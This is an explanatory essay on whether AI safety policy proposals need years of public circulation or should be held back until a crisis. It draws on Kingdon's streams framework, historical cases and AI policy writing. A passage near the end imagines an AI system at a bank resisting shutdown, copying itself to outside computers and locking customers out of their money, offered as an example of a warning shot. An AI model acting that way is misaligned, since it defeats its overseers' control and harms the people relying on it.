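# Whether policy ideas need years of public circulation before adoption

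## How proposals become law, and where the disagreement lies

Governments seldom adopt a proposal soon after someone first thinks of it. Scholars of policymaking usually argue that officials, interest groups and perhaps the public must first get used to the idea, often over years, and that the idea then waits for a political opening. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, suggest instead that certain proposals be worked out in full, kept out of public view, and brought forward when a crisis makes them possible. Both sides tend to draw on the same account of how policy gets made.

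### Streams, windows and the people who join them

The picture comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon wanted to explain why some subjects reach a government's agenda, the short list of matters officials take seriously at a given moment, while others never do. He described three streams running side by side. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The policy stream contains proposals. The politics stream contains elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from interest groups. Fehsenfeld (2021) explains in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy* that Kingdon found the streams largely independent, so a workable proposal may not exist when a problem becomes urgent, and the politics may be hostile even when both are in place.

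A policy window is a short period when attention to a problem and political conditions make a change in policy possible. Crises, accidents and policy entrepreneurs can open one. Policy entrepreneurs are people who put time, money or reputation into promoting a proposal they hope to see adopted. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Signé (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and campaigners, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Most proposals take shape inside a policy community, made up of the officials, legislative staff, academics, lobbyists and think tanks who work on one subject and criticize one another's drafts.

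Suppose a town has a busy road beside a school, and parents have complained about it for ten years. A council engineer once designed a raised crossing and filed the drawing, but the councillors won their seats by promising to spend less and have not built it. Then, four months before an election, a car hits a child. At the next council meeting, a retired teacher who has spent two years of evenings on the problem presents the engineer's drawing and a price, and the council votes for the crossing that night. The accident and the coming election opened the policy window, and the teacher was the policy entrepreneur. The policy community was just the engineer and a few colleagues in the roads office. If the teacher had presented the drawing a year later, with the election over and the child back at school, the council might well not have approved the crossing.

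In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report 645 peer-reviewed articles that applied this framework between 2000 and 2022. They also state its main idea as a single hypothesis, that the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready for someone to join them, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. The hypothesis doesn't specify a number of years, so the disagreement about circulation is over what "ready" requires of the policy stream.

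Kingdon also wrote about how issues reach the agenda in the United States, not about lawmaking as a whole, and many issues that reach the agenda go no further. Later scholars therefore added a stage in which people with formal power, such as ministers and party leaders, bargain for a majority by offering concessions and package deals. Signé cites work by Øvald (2024) suggesting that an opening on the agenda usually produces a commitment to act rather than a finished proposal. If so, a government may promise action after a crisis well before anyone settles the text, leaving time for both opponents and anyone with a draft ready to step in.

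### What "circulation" can mean

The parents had talked about the road for a decade, so they would say the school crossing had been in circulation for years before the council adopted it. A councillor who first saw the drawing on the night of the vote would disagree.

Both would be right, because the word can mean at least four things. People may know about the problem. They may know the general remedy, such as a tax on pollution or a licence for AI developers. They may have read the detailed text, with its definitions, thresholds and penalties. Or they may know that a particular group is pushing the proposal, which can decide their opinion of it before they read it.

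Two American cases in Fehsenfeld's study show the difference between public demand and technical feasibility. Before Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, campaigners inside and outside Congress had published best-selling books on air pollution and held meetings around the country. Public demand grew so strong that the two parties competed to offer bills, and the Act passed almost unanimously despite acknowledged flaws in its text. The cap-and-trade bill of 2009–10 would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Studies supported its technical feasibility, and most voters favoured action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The bill passed the House narrowly and never came to a vote in the Senate.

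Fehsenfeld examined only four cases and calls the conclusions tentative. Cap and trade also had other troubles. The Obama administration did not engage, and a large environmental coalition withdrew its support after the sponsors had made many concessions to industry. Even so, the two cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that circulation is a single thing, because Congress passed a flawed text about a famous problem but did not pass a well-studied text.

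Policy entrepreneurs sometimes deliberately publicize an idea while keeping the text of the proposal private. Signé describes advocates who build a broad coalition to spread an idea but write the specific proposal in a small, closed network to keep opponents out.

It also matters who has heard an idea. Specialists are one audience, elected officials and the companies, unions and campaign groups that lobby them are another, and the general public is a third. An idea known to one may not have reached the others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while federal policy was removing barriers for the industry. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the director of the think tank CeSIA counted 40 sitting members of Congress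 who by mid-2026 had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI systems. That is about 7% of Congress, although the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. So the general idea that there should be rules had reached most of the public, while the specific problem that most worries AI safety advocates had reached only a small part of Congress.

Public interest also does not automatically carry over to officials. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention only when people were discussing the economic side of AI, not when they were discussing its ethics.

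The statement that policy ideas need years of circulation has four possible meanings and three possible audiences, so it could be any of twelve different claims. The table shows what would have to be true for each claim before a policy window opens.

| | Specialists | Elected officials and organized interests | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Researchers broadly agree that the danger is real | Legislators and lobbies already treat it as a live issue | Voters understand the danger well enough to recognize it when something goes wrong |
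| The general idea | Experts have argued over the remedy and dropped its weaker versions | Legislators have heard it often enough that it no longer sounds strange | Voters have met the remedy and can live with it |
| The detailed text | Lawyers and engineers have hunted for faults in the draft | Staff, companies and campaign groups have bargained over the clauses | Voters have followed an argument about the clauses |
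| The group behind it | Colleagues know the drafters' work | Officials know and trust the sponsors | Voters recognize the campaign and do not hold it against the proposal |

The claim that voters must first follow an argument about a bill's clauses is hard to believe, because few statutes would exist if it were true. It is quite plausible that officials must trust whoever brings them a draft in an emergency, but an advocate can spend years earning that trust without publishing the draft. Public understanding of the problem is a separate matter. Elmore argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that a disaster will not move people unless they immediately see how it connects to the danger from AI. That is a reason to explain the problem widely, whether or not the draft is published.

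A held-back proposal is one that its drafters have worked out in detail but deliberately do not publicize until a policy window opens. They keep the text, and usually their own part in it, from organized interests and the public, but they don't need to hide the problem and may show the draft to a few experts. If historians found that most adopted ideas had spent twenty years in academic journals, that would be strong evidence against consulting nobody, but only weak evidence against consulting many specialists while keeping the draft from lobbies. Public circulation in the full sense means open publication and discussion, so that supporters and opponents alike can find the proposal. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, recommends getting short proposals in front of the relevant congressional staff and officials before a crisis, so that they think of the solution when the problem turns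 urgent. This circulates the text among officials without requiring the general public to see it.

### Why the question is pressing for AI safety

Governments have been unwilling to adopt some AI safety proposals, such as a halt to the most advanced development or a treaty with outside inspection. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judged that binding international coordination on many aspects of AI was close to impossible. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Leahy and Gabe, who have discussed pauses with politicians, investors and AI safety researchers, say that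 people who would like AI progress to stop often respond to such obstacles by advocating only what looks feasible, for fear that officials will otherwise take them less seriously.

What looks feasible can change fast, though. Wilkinson and colleagues think that an AI crisis could quickly weaken resistance and make coordination possible, and they urge governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance. AI safety advocates use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident that is alarming enough to change what governments will consider but is not itself an unrecoverable catastrophe. The range of proposals under discussion has already widened. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, over the summer of 2026 a bipartisan US bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, and leading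 scientists called for a new international body to help contain AI risks.

Companies also release new AI capabilities faster than policymakers can react to them, according to *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ordinary policy campaigns can take years. In one of Fehsenfeld's cases, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington group, lobbied from 2010 to 2018 for much more federal spending on energy research. Congress raised the annual budgets by 1.5%, which Fehsenfeld reasonably treats as a success, since the Trump administration wanted to eliminate them. That campaign took eight years, whereas Anthropic itself expected roughly human-level AI in two to three years, according to *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo from early 2026.

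In most fields, advocates who lose a vote can try again at the next election, because the risk stays about the same in the meantime. gabsherm points out that this may not be possible with AI. If so, there is less time both for a proposal to become familiar and for a crisis to arrive.

### The two positions

The case for circulation is that the people who will vote on a proposal and fight over it must find it familiar and acceptable before an opportunity to pass it arises. Kingdon called the process of getting them there "softening up." On this view, advocates should publish early and keep repeating themselves, even while the proposal has no chance of passing.

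The argument for holding a proposal back is that some proposals can pass only in a crisis, and earlier publicity mostly gives opponents time to organize. On this view, advocates should finish the text in advance, keep it private, and release it when a crisis comes.

Many people take positions in between. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that early pushes for binding AI rules had left behind an organized opposition, and advised advocates to choose carefully when to make the issue political. This advice favors later timing but does not call for secrecy. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation in the short term while building government capacity. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the post's author says that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, mainly worked to prepare legislation,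 talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis, but also asked legislators to pass the bill immediately, without much hope that they would.

Hardly anyone in this debate recommends improvising. According to the February 2020 memo, nobody has time to think once policymakers are in crisis mode, and every AI organization should keep a detailed plan of what it would do. Both camps want a finished text, but they disagree on four points about who should see it beforehand.

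1. Past timing. Ideas that became law may have circulated for years, but the length of time means little without knowing which audience had heard them. A long history among legislators and lobbies would support the case for circulation far more than a long history among specialists.

2. The record of private plans. Officials have sometimes drafted a measure in a small circle and produced it in an emergency. The holding-back position needs such measures to have passed, and to have survived once the emergency was over.

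3. The effect of publicity. Leicht expects the opponents of SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, to be more effective next time, because they now know one another and know which lines of attack to use. CeSIA's director thinks policymakers come round only after hearing the same message repeatedly from independent people. Each may be right about different proposals.

4. The chance of a timely window. Holding a proposal back gains nothing if no usable crisis comes before the harm is irreversible, and Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, warns that near misses rarely make national headlines and that investigators may trace a disaster to AI only after attention has moved on. If the crisis comes next spring, on the other hand, a campaign that needs five years to make its proposal familiar will have had a few months.

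## The case for years of circulation

Kingdon thought that most of the work on a successful proposal happens while few people outside the policy community are paying attention. *Garbage Can*, a University of Utah page of extracts from Kingdon's 1984 book, describes how members of that community try out ideas on one another. They go to lunch, circulate papers, publish articles, hold hearings, give testimony, and draft and push bills. Someone proposes an idea, colleagues object, and the proposer revises it and tries again. Kingdon wrote that this often takes years and may never finish.

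John Kingdon compared the development of policy ideas to the "primeval soup" in which molecules bumped into one another before life began. Ideas also collide and combine, and most of them fade. Change comes more from people recombining old ideas than from anyone adding new ones. A bill on AI might borrow licensing from nuclear power and incident reporting from aviation, for example, so legislators seeing it for the first time would already know most of its parts.

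Some of the activities on Kingdon's list are public, such as publishing articles, while others are private, such as conversations over lunch. His account therefore more clearly supports showing an idea to many specialists than to the public.

### What a proposal has to survive

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list five tests that Kingdon thought an idea usually has to pass. It must be technically feasible, meaning it would work if officials carried it out. It must fit the specialists' values. Its expected cost must be tolerable, so advocates often scale ideas back. The public, or some important part of it, should be likely to accept the idea, and there should be a reasonable chance that elected decision makers will be receptive.

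At this stage, specialists forecast whether voters and legislators would accept an idea. They can do this before either group has heard of it, so a proposal could pass all five tests while the public knows nothing about it. But the forecasts may be wrong. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, mentions a study of German labour market reforms in which key figures misjudged the national mood. A small group that has shown its draft to nobody has even less information to base a forecast on than people that close to power.

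"Softening up" also involves two kinds of change. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that participants modify an idea as it passes among them, and that they may also have to get used to it. A few candid lawyers and engineers might repair a draft in a month. Several hundred officials, staff members and lobbyists will take longer to get used to it, and they need to see it before they can begin.

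Once a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." He added that the proposal must already have gone through discussion, revision and further trial. People who favour holding proposals back would dispute that addition. They could also point to Kingdon's description of advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand," which resembles their own plan, but Kingdon's advocates have usually been talking about their solutions for years. Herweg and colleagues suggest counting people as members of a policy community if they contribute ideas that the other members are aware of, which would not yet include someone who has kept a draft from everyone.

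Circulating a general idea without a worked-out text can fail too. Cairney describes how British governments were enthusiastic about "prevention", or intervening earlier in people's lives to reduce the later need for public services. The idea had wide support, but policymakers hardly discussed how to deliver it, and the resulting policy was often too vague to put into practice.

A known solution may also help a problem get attention. Cairney says that policymakers will not dwell on problems that cannot be solved. If legislators suspect that no law could control advanced AI, they have little reason to hold a hearing on the danger, and a credible published remedy might change their minds. Advocates of withholding proposals may find this argument especially hard to answer, because it means that keeping a remedy secret could make officials less likely to take up the problem at all.

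### Kingdon's evidence

Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon carried out four waves of interviews, 247 in total, with people working on federal health and transportation policy in the United States. He also compiled 23 case studies. Because he returned each year, he could watch subjects rise and fall on the agenda instead of relying entirely on people's memories.

Four years is still short for studying a process that may take decades. Kingdon had to rely on documents and recollection for the earlier history of an idea. Many of the people he interviewed were specialists, who may think that discussions among specialists matter a great deal. He also did not compare how often proposals became law when they had circulated and when they had not.

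Health and transportation were also established subjects, with agencies, lobbies and experts who had long dealt with one another. Cairney points out that solutions may take so long to soften in Washington partly because so many people can change them. Cairney and Zahariadis note that a single party can dominate the legislative process in a country like Britain. A proposal there might need the support of a minister and a few advisers, while an American one would need the support of committees in both houses of Congress.

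These points don't refute Kingdon's description, which is good evidence of how specialists in two American fields developed proposals in the late 1970s. It is weaker evidence that a proposal in another field must circulate for any particular number of years.

### The health maintenance organization case

One of Kingdon's own cases, the health maintenance organization (HMO), looks at first like a counterexample. An HMO charges its members a fixed amount in advance to provide their medical care. It therefore has a reason to keep them healthy and its costs down, whereas a doctor who charges for each visit earns more when patients come more often.

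In early 1970 the Nixon administration was worried about the rising cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older and poorer Americans, and wanted an initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minneapolis, suggested to officials in the health department that the government promote health maintenance organisations (HMOs). Within weeks the proposal had become a presidential initiative.

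Ellwood gave these organizations a new name, but Americans had long known the arrangement as prepaid group practice. The Kaiser health plan in California had opened to the public in the 1940s, and health specialists had argued about such plans for decades. Officials in 1970 could visit a working example and look at its accounts.

The case therefore supports Kingdon on the general idea but not on the detailed proposal. Specialists had known the remedy for a generation, but Ellwood did not need to spend years publicizing a particular federal plan before the administration took it up. An advocate of holding back could reasonably cite Ellwood's experience with the federal plan. But some AI safety proposals have no existing model comparable to Kaiser. No country has ever run an international halt to advanced AI development, so officials hearing about one for the first time in a crisis would have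 no working example to visit.

The president's initiative still needed legislation, and Congress did not pass the Health Maintenance Organization Act until December 1973. By then legislators had added requirements that made it hard for HMOs to compete with ordinary insurance. Congress relaxed some of these requirements in 1976. Much of the bargaining that Kingdon would expect before a window opens therefore took place after the president had committed himself, and it changed the policy considerably.

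### Why some ideas need less time

Cairney says that nobody knows how long softening takes. Kingdon's comparison with evolution suggests slow progress, perhaps over decades. Smith compares ideas to chameleons, which can change quickly to suit new surroundings.

In a 1989 article on American foreign policy, the political scientists Robert Durant and Paul Diehl distinguished how quickly a policy idea develops from how new it is. A new idea can develop quickly or slowly, and so can one that extends something familiar.

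| | Develops quickly | Develops slowly |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | Quantum | Emergent |
| Extension of a familiar idea | Convergent | Gradualist |

HMOs fit the "convergent" box, since officials quickly took up something that specialists already knew. The "quantum" box matters most for a really new AI proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis, citing Durant and Diehl, suggest that foreign policy may be an exception to part of Kingdon's account. In domestic policy, a president can draw attention to a problem but usually depends on others to produce the solution and on Congress to approve it. A president may be able to do more of this alone in foreign policy. An emergency agreement between the United States and China on AI would probably look more like foreign policy than like the health policy Kingdon studied, so it might need less softening up.

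Zahariadis and Allen (1995), in *Ideas, Networks, and Policy Streams*, compared how Britain and Germany came to sell state-owned companies. They argue that the structure of specialist networks affects policy innovation, that solutions a country has already adopted favour some later ideas over others, and that ideas become associated with particular political coalitions.

Zahariadis later combined this work with Durant and Diehl's four types. Large, competitive communities that are easy to enter tend to develop new ideas quickly and familiar ones slowly. Small communities whose members mostly agree tend to take a long time over a new idea but can act fast on one they know.

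The AI policy community is young, growing and full of disagreement, so it may take up a new proposal faster than the American health specialists Kingdon studied in the 1970s. Signé also reports work by Khan and colleagues (2025) suggesting that online organizing can expand a policy community rapidly. Both points weaken the case for *years* of circulation, but not the case for circulating the proposal.

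Cairney describes several ways in which advocates can shorten the process:

- They can take the proposal to a friendlier institution. Campaigners for a ban on smoking in public places in Scotland presented it as a public health measure, which the Scottish Parliament could decide, instead of a workplace safety measure, which belonged to the UK Parliament at Westminster. Cairney expected many similar moves to follow but did not see another in the next ten years.

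- They can import a solution that another country or an international body has already softened. Most countries accepted the same package of tobacco controls under a World Health Organization treaty, but very few had the political conditions to adopt the measures, and implementation has been very uneven.

- They can work at a smaller scale. One person may be able to influence the problem, the proposal and the politics together in a city or a small agency. Cairney's examples include the London congestion charge and a Canadian town's emergency management policy.

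Copying a policy from elsewhere saves time at home only because people there have already spent that time on it. A state legislature could copy another state's published AI law, but not a draft withheld from the public.

Crises are the most important exception. Cairney cites Peter Hall's work on Britain, which identified rare occasions when a crisis discredited both the old ideas and their defenders, so the usual rules of softening up no longer applied. Advocates of holding back hope for something similar after a serious AI incident. But Hall's main example was the British government's turn to monetarism, the doctrine that governments should control inflation by controlling the money supply. Economists and financial journalists had argued about monetarism in public well before Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979. The crisis may have removed the need to persuade the Treasury's existing experts,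 but the doctrine the government adopted was not new.

Many windows open without a crisis. A study of Canadian politics by Howlett, which Cairney also cites, suggests that elections are the most frequent source of opportunities for policy change. A campaign to circulate an idea publicly can work towards an election because its date is roughly known, unlike the date of an AI disaster.

### How well scholars have tested the framework

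Kingdon's framework is popular but much less well tested. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the framework. Only 334, about one in ten, applied it. Critics say that many applications lack rigour and do not define or measure the main concepts consistently. The work quotes an earlier review by Jones and others, which found that scholars use the same vocabulary without sharing the same definitions.

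Herweg and colleagues report that most scholars who use the framework do not test its hypotheses. They also found that studies of the European Union each defined the politics stream differently, which makes their results nearly impossible to compare. Signé describes a more basic doubt about whether the framework can produce testable hypotheses at all or only describe what happened.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because most studies look at subjects that reached the agenda. Herweg and colleagues want researchers to look as well at windows that opened and closed without any change. Suppose a researcher finds that specialists had discussed the ideas behind 45 of 50 new laws for at least ten years. A study of only those laws couldn't show whether specialists had also discussed 90% of the *rejected* ideas for that long. If they had, the length of discussion wouldn't help predict which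 ideas succeed.

Scholars have also tested the framework least in technology and defence, the areas that most resemble AI. Health, governance and the environment account for 65% of the applications that DeLeo and colleagues counted, and education, economics and energy for another 16%. Technology and defence share the remaining 19% with agriculture, the arts and several other fields.

Herweg and colleagues, for example, have tried to fix these problems by proposing that the policy stream is ready when at least one available alternative meets the criteria for survival. Under this rule, a proposal that is feasible, affordable and acceptable after three months is ready then. On this reading, "years" describes how long proposals usually take to become acceptable, and a well-connected group with a good draft might manage it sooner.

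### Friedman's ideas "lying around"

People who want to prepare for a crisis often quote the economist Milton Friedman. In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas "lying around." Taken alone, the remark could support either side, because advocates of holding back can read it as advice to have a plan ready, even an unpublished one.

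The context suggests otherwise, because Friedman was explaining why anyone should write books like *Capitalism and Freedom*, which had by then been on sale for twenty years. He thought such books gave people something to argue about and, more importantly, kept options open until circumstances made change necessary. He saw the job as developing alternatives to existing policies and keeping them alive and available while they were still politically impossible. An idea is "lying around" in this sense when people other than its author can find it and use it.

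Friedman was describing his own side's strategy and had an obvious reason to believe that his books had been useful, so his remark clearly states the case for circulation but is hardly evidence for it. It also leaves open who needs to be able to find the idea. Economists and students can find a book that is in every university library, but a minister's adviser with an urgent deadline may need something shorter.

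### The argument applied to AI

In a 2023 conversation on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, host Rob Wiblin and Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who has long written about how Congress works, discussed whether people worried about AI should prepare policies for a moment when governments suddenly want to act. Klein said the ideas should be "on the shelf, not in your drawer," meaning already public when that moment comes.

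Klein's conditions are that policymakers have the idea available to them, trust the people it comes from, and already have a relationship with those people. An advocate can email a finished bill to a Senate office in a minute, but a staff member who has never heard of the sender has to decide whether the bill is competent and whose interests it serves. In an emergency, the staff member may call someone familiar instead. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, Kingdon similarly thought that well-established policy communities may resist initiatives from less experienced advocates.

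Klein's argument is a good one for starting early, because trust and relationships take time to build. A group that earned this trust without publishing its emergency bill could show the bill only to the congressional staff it knows best, so few offices would have it on hand. If those staff members changed jobs or their party lost its majority, the group would have to start again with people who knew neither the group nor its bill.

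Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy and wrote *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, makes a broader case for persuading people immediately. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought there should be more advocates than researchers. In his view, the central problem is that AI companies have bad private incentives, which governments have to change. Another research paper doesn't change those incentives unless someone takes it to lawmakers.

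This is partly an argument about staff. A movement that employs mostly researchers will probably have good drafts when a crisis comes, but few people whom legislators know and will listen to. Hiring and training advocates takes time, and they then need more time to meet officials. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy organization, so he had an interest in the conclusion, and advocacy does not guarantee success, since many AI bills have stalled after publication. But the point about capacity does not depend on whether those bills passed. Even a group that plans to hold its text back will need advocates when it releases it.

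Elmore's post *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* is about the public as well as officials. The title refers to the hope that a frightening incident will rescue a campaign that has not persuaded people by itself. Elmore thinks people will learn nothing from the incident unless they have already heard the explanation.

Suppose an AI system at a large bank resists being shut down, copies itself to outside computers, and leaves customers without access to their money for two days. One legislator has heard for a year that advanced AI systems might act to avoid being switched off. She recognizes what has happened and asks whether other companies' systems could do the same. Another legislator, who has never heard the idea, sees a technical failure and asks why the bank had no backup. If the bank's press office blames a software fault, he has no particular reason to doubt it. By the time investigators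 publish their report, he may already have voted for a law on backup systems.

Research on disasters and policy agendas supports this part of the argument. Cairney and Zahariadis report Kingdon's view that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds." Signé cites Birkland's finding that crises and accidents do not automatically open policy windows. Their effect may depend on whether the public is already interested in the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. Advocates can work on all three conditions before an incident, but any of them is very hard to create in the week after one.

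Advocates who explain the danger widely may find it hard to keep the remedy private. A legislator persuaded that AI systems could escape human control is likely to ask what Congress should do. The advocate could give a general answer, such as licensing or a power to shut systems down, and withhold the draft text. That would probably satisfy most people at a first meeting. But a legislator who asks for the text and hears that it will be available after a disaster may reasonably wonder what is in it, and may trust the advocate less when the disaster comes.

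## The case for holding proposals back until a crisis

An advocate who keeps a finished draft from legislators can lose some of their trust. The argument for doing it anyway is that publishing some proposals early does more harm. Hardly anyone has defended complete secrecy in print, perhaps partly because people with a hidden plan have little reason to write about it. But several writers on AI policy have defended milder kinds of waiting, and their reasons are stronger together than any one is alone.

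### Who recommends waiting

The closest thing to a general rule against publicity dates from August 2017, when Freitas-Groff reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful for the time being. They thought even outreach to elites should wait, because nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so advocates had little to ask for, and because regulation might restrict careful developers while careless ones carried on. One answer compared working on AI safety in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff was not fully convinced, and thought that friendly outreach need not polarize anyone. These were reasons to delay outreach when no finished proposal existed, which is different from holding back a finished one.

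A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum came closer to defending held-back proposals. In reply to Elmore's post on warning shots, the commenter advised advocates to keep "some things in reserve", including binders of policy proposals ready for when an opportunity arises, and to build relationships in the meantime instead of pushing directly for change. Elmore did not object to the suggestions but replied that someone still has to lay the groundwork before anything big happens.

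In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Whittlestone recommends drawing up blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible today but might not be later. These blueprints could be published on a website. Whittlestone also urges advocates to argue publicly for AI safety now and to look for measures that also serve a government's other goals.

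The March 2026 paper from Chatham House has the most detail on how to prepare. States would have to settle the core of a "dormant" agreement in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. The rest would come in modules that governments could match to whatever crisis occurred. States could leave formal approval for later.

But a text that several governments have negotiated is not a secret. The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it, and they had discussed the idea openly since 2009, when countries began submitting proposals at meetings of the ozone treaty.

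### Opponents gain time to organize

Suppose a group has drafted a bill that would make AI companies pay for any large-scale harm their systems cause. A few companies would bear nearly all of the cost, while everyone else would share the benefit. Publishing the bill three years before a crisis gives those companies three years to find allies, hire lobbyists and learn which criticisms work, whereas publishing it the day after the crisis may give them only three weeks to do so.

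The argument has three premises: organized interests would fight the proposal if they knew about it, they need time to fight it well, and they would gain more from that time than supporters would. If all three are true, the drafters should wait. The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Secrecy also takes time away from supporters, and whether publicity helps opponents more is an empirical question.

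The argument for holding a proposal back until a crisis fits a short proposal that legislators could understand in a day and that a few rich companies would pay for. It fits a 300-page bill badly, because three weeks is also too short to build support for the details.

The opponents whom drafters fear most are already organized, which limits the value of surprise. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending by the industry. A company with a Washington office can start opposing a new bill the day it appears. Surprise would work better against universities, hospitals or small software firms, which have no such office, but those are the groups whose objections drafters most need to hear.

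In an essay written after the Paris AI summit of early 2025, Leicht discusses "Secret Congress", a name for how American legislators of both parties pass measures that attract little public attention. Leicht thinks this works only if a policy costs little money and carries little political risk. Otherwise, one side has a reason to publicize it and score points with it. So the proposals that publicity would hurt most are also the least likely to avoid it once a legislator introduces them.

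### The first sponsors can give a proposal a lasting label

Officials judge a proposal partly by who else supports it. Politicians at the edge of their party have less to lose, so they are often the first to sponsor a proposal that has no chance of passing. Other people then associate the proposal with them, and that is hard to undo. A drafter who accepts this argument would wait until a crisis gives mainstream politicians in both parties a reason to sponsor the proposal.

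Leicht wrote in a 2025 essay that American officials had come to see AI safety as Biden-era technology regulation, and that they could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht advised advocates to preserve political capital "at almost all costs" and to stay out of fights over laws that would make little difference.

The same thing happened to a specific proposal a year later, in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction, which would in effect pause the development of the most advanced AI. Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue* that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. He expects other moderates to condemn the pause too, because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI bills are not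 hostile to technology. Anyone who brings a more carefully drafted pause to Congress after a crisis will have to deal with the idea's bad reputation.

A general argument for delay comes from outside AI policy. Schubert (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, discusses whether the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, should ally itself with a political party. Schubert defines the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of getting back:

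reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning to A)

Publishing a proposal is almost irreversible. A group that holds back a draft can still publish it later, but once the proposal is out, the group cannot make its opponents forget what they read.

Schubert also argues that keeping an option open has no value if nobody will learn anything useful in the meantime, and may have little value if the best opportunities are fleeting. People who expect human-level AI within three years should therefore give the argument for delay less weight than people who expect it in thirty.

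The main weakness of the argument about labels is that holding back a proposal doesn't stop others from publishing their own version. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, for example, could introduce a moratorium without any think tank's approval. If the people with the most careful version of an idea stay silent, someone else will probably publish a cruder one that shapes the idea's reputation.

Leicht has also warned against building a popular movement, which is easy to confuse with publishing proposals. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, gives two reasons. Opponents could blame respected policy groups for the worst behavior of protesters, and politicians may dismiss support as "astroturf", meaning a campaign that only looks spontaneous. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike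 down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opposition to the moratorium counted for so much because senators believed it was genuine.

Leicht would prefer small groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as the youth organization Encode. A think tank can follow this advice about organizing people and still publish a bill. Hiding the bill might even make the astroturf problem worse. Leicht says senior officials already watch where AI safety money comes from. If a group with the same funders released a complete bill two days after a disaster, those officials would probably ask how long the group had been holding it.

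### Advocates spend credibility on requests that sound extreme

Suppose an advocate asks a Senate staff member to support international inspection of every large data center. The staff member thinks the idea is absurd and stops returning the advocate's calls, including one about a modest bill on incident reporting. Eighteen months later an AI system causes a week of blackouts and inspection no longer sounds absurd, but the advocate has already lost the contact.

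The argument rests on the assumption that credibility is limited, that extreme requests use it up, and that a crisis would make the same requests sound moderate. If so, advocates should ask for modest things first and save the extreme requests for a crisis. The Forum reader who wanted proposals in reserve also said that some ways of talking about risk reduce advocates' influence today but would look appropriate once a policy window opened. The argument applies to emergency shutdowns, intrusive inspections and a halt to development, but not to incident reporting, which already sounds reasonable to most people.

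Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might develop, made a related argument about pausing AI development in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Shulman expects AI progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. Having six months instead of two to make systems safe could then matter a great deal, and clear evidence of what AI can do would make governments readier to act. An early voluntary pause might use up the opportunity for a later one and would shift influence to the companies that cared least about the risks. Shulman would therefore rank a pause low among the things to ask of policymakers.

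Shulman argued that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was a mistake on the merits, but said that a binding agreement among all the great powers might be different. The argument is about when to pause and what to request first, so an advocate could follow it fully and still publish a detailed plan for a later pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a similar idea, the "surgical pause", in which developers would stop just before creating dangerous AI. By then, safety researchers would have more advanced systems to study. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years without losing its lead. The post acknowledges the obvious problem that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is.

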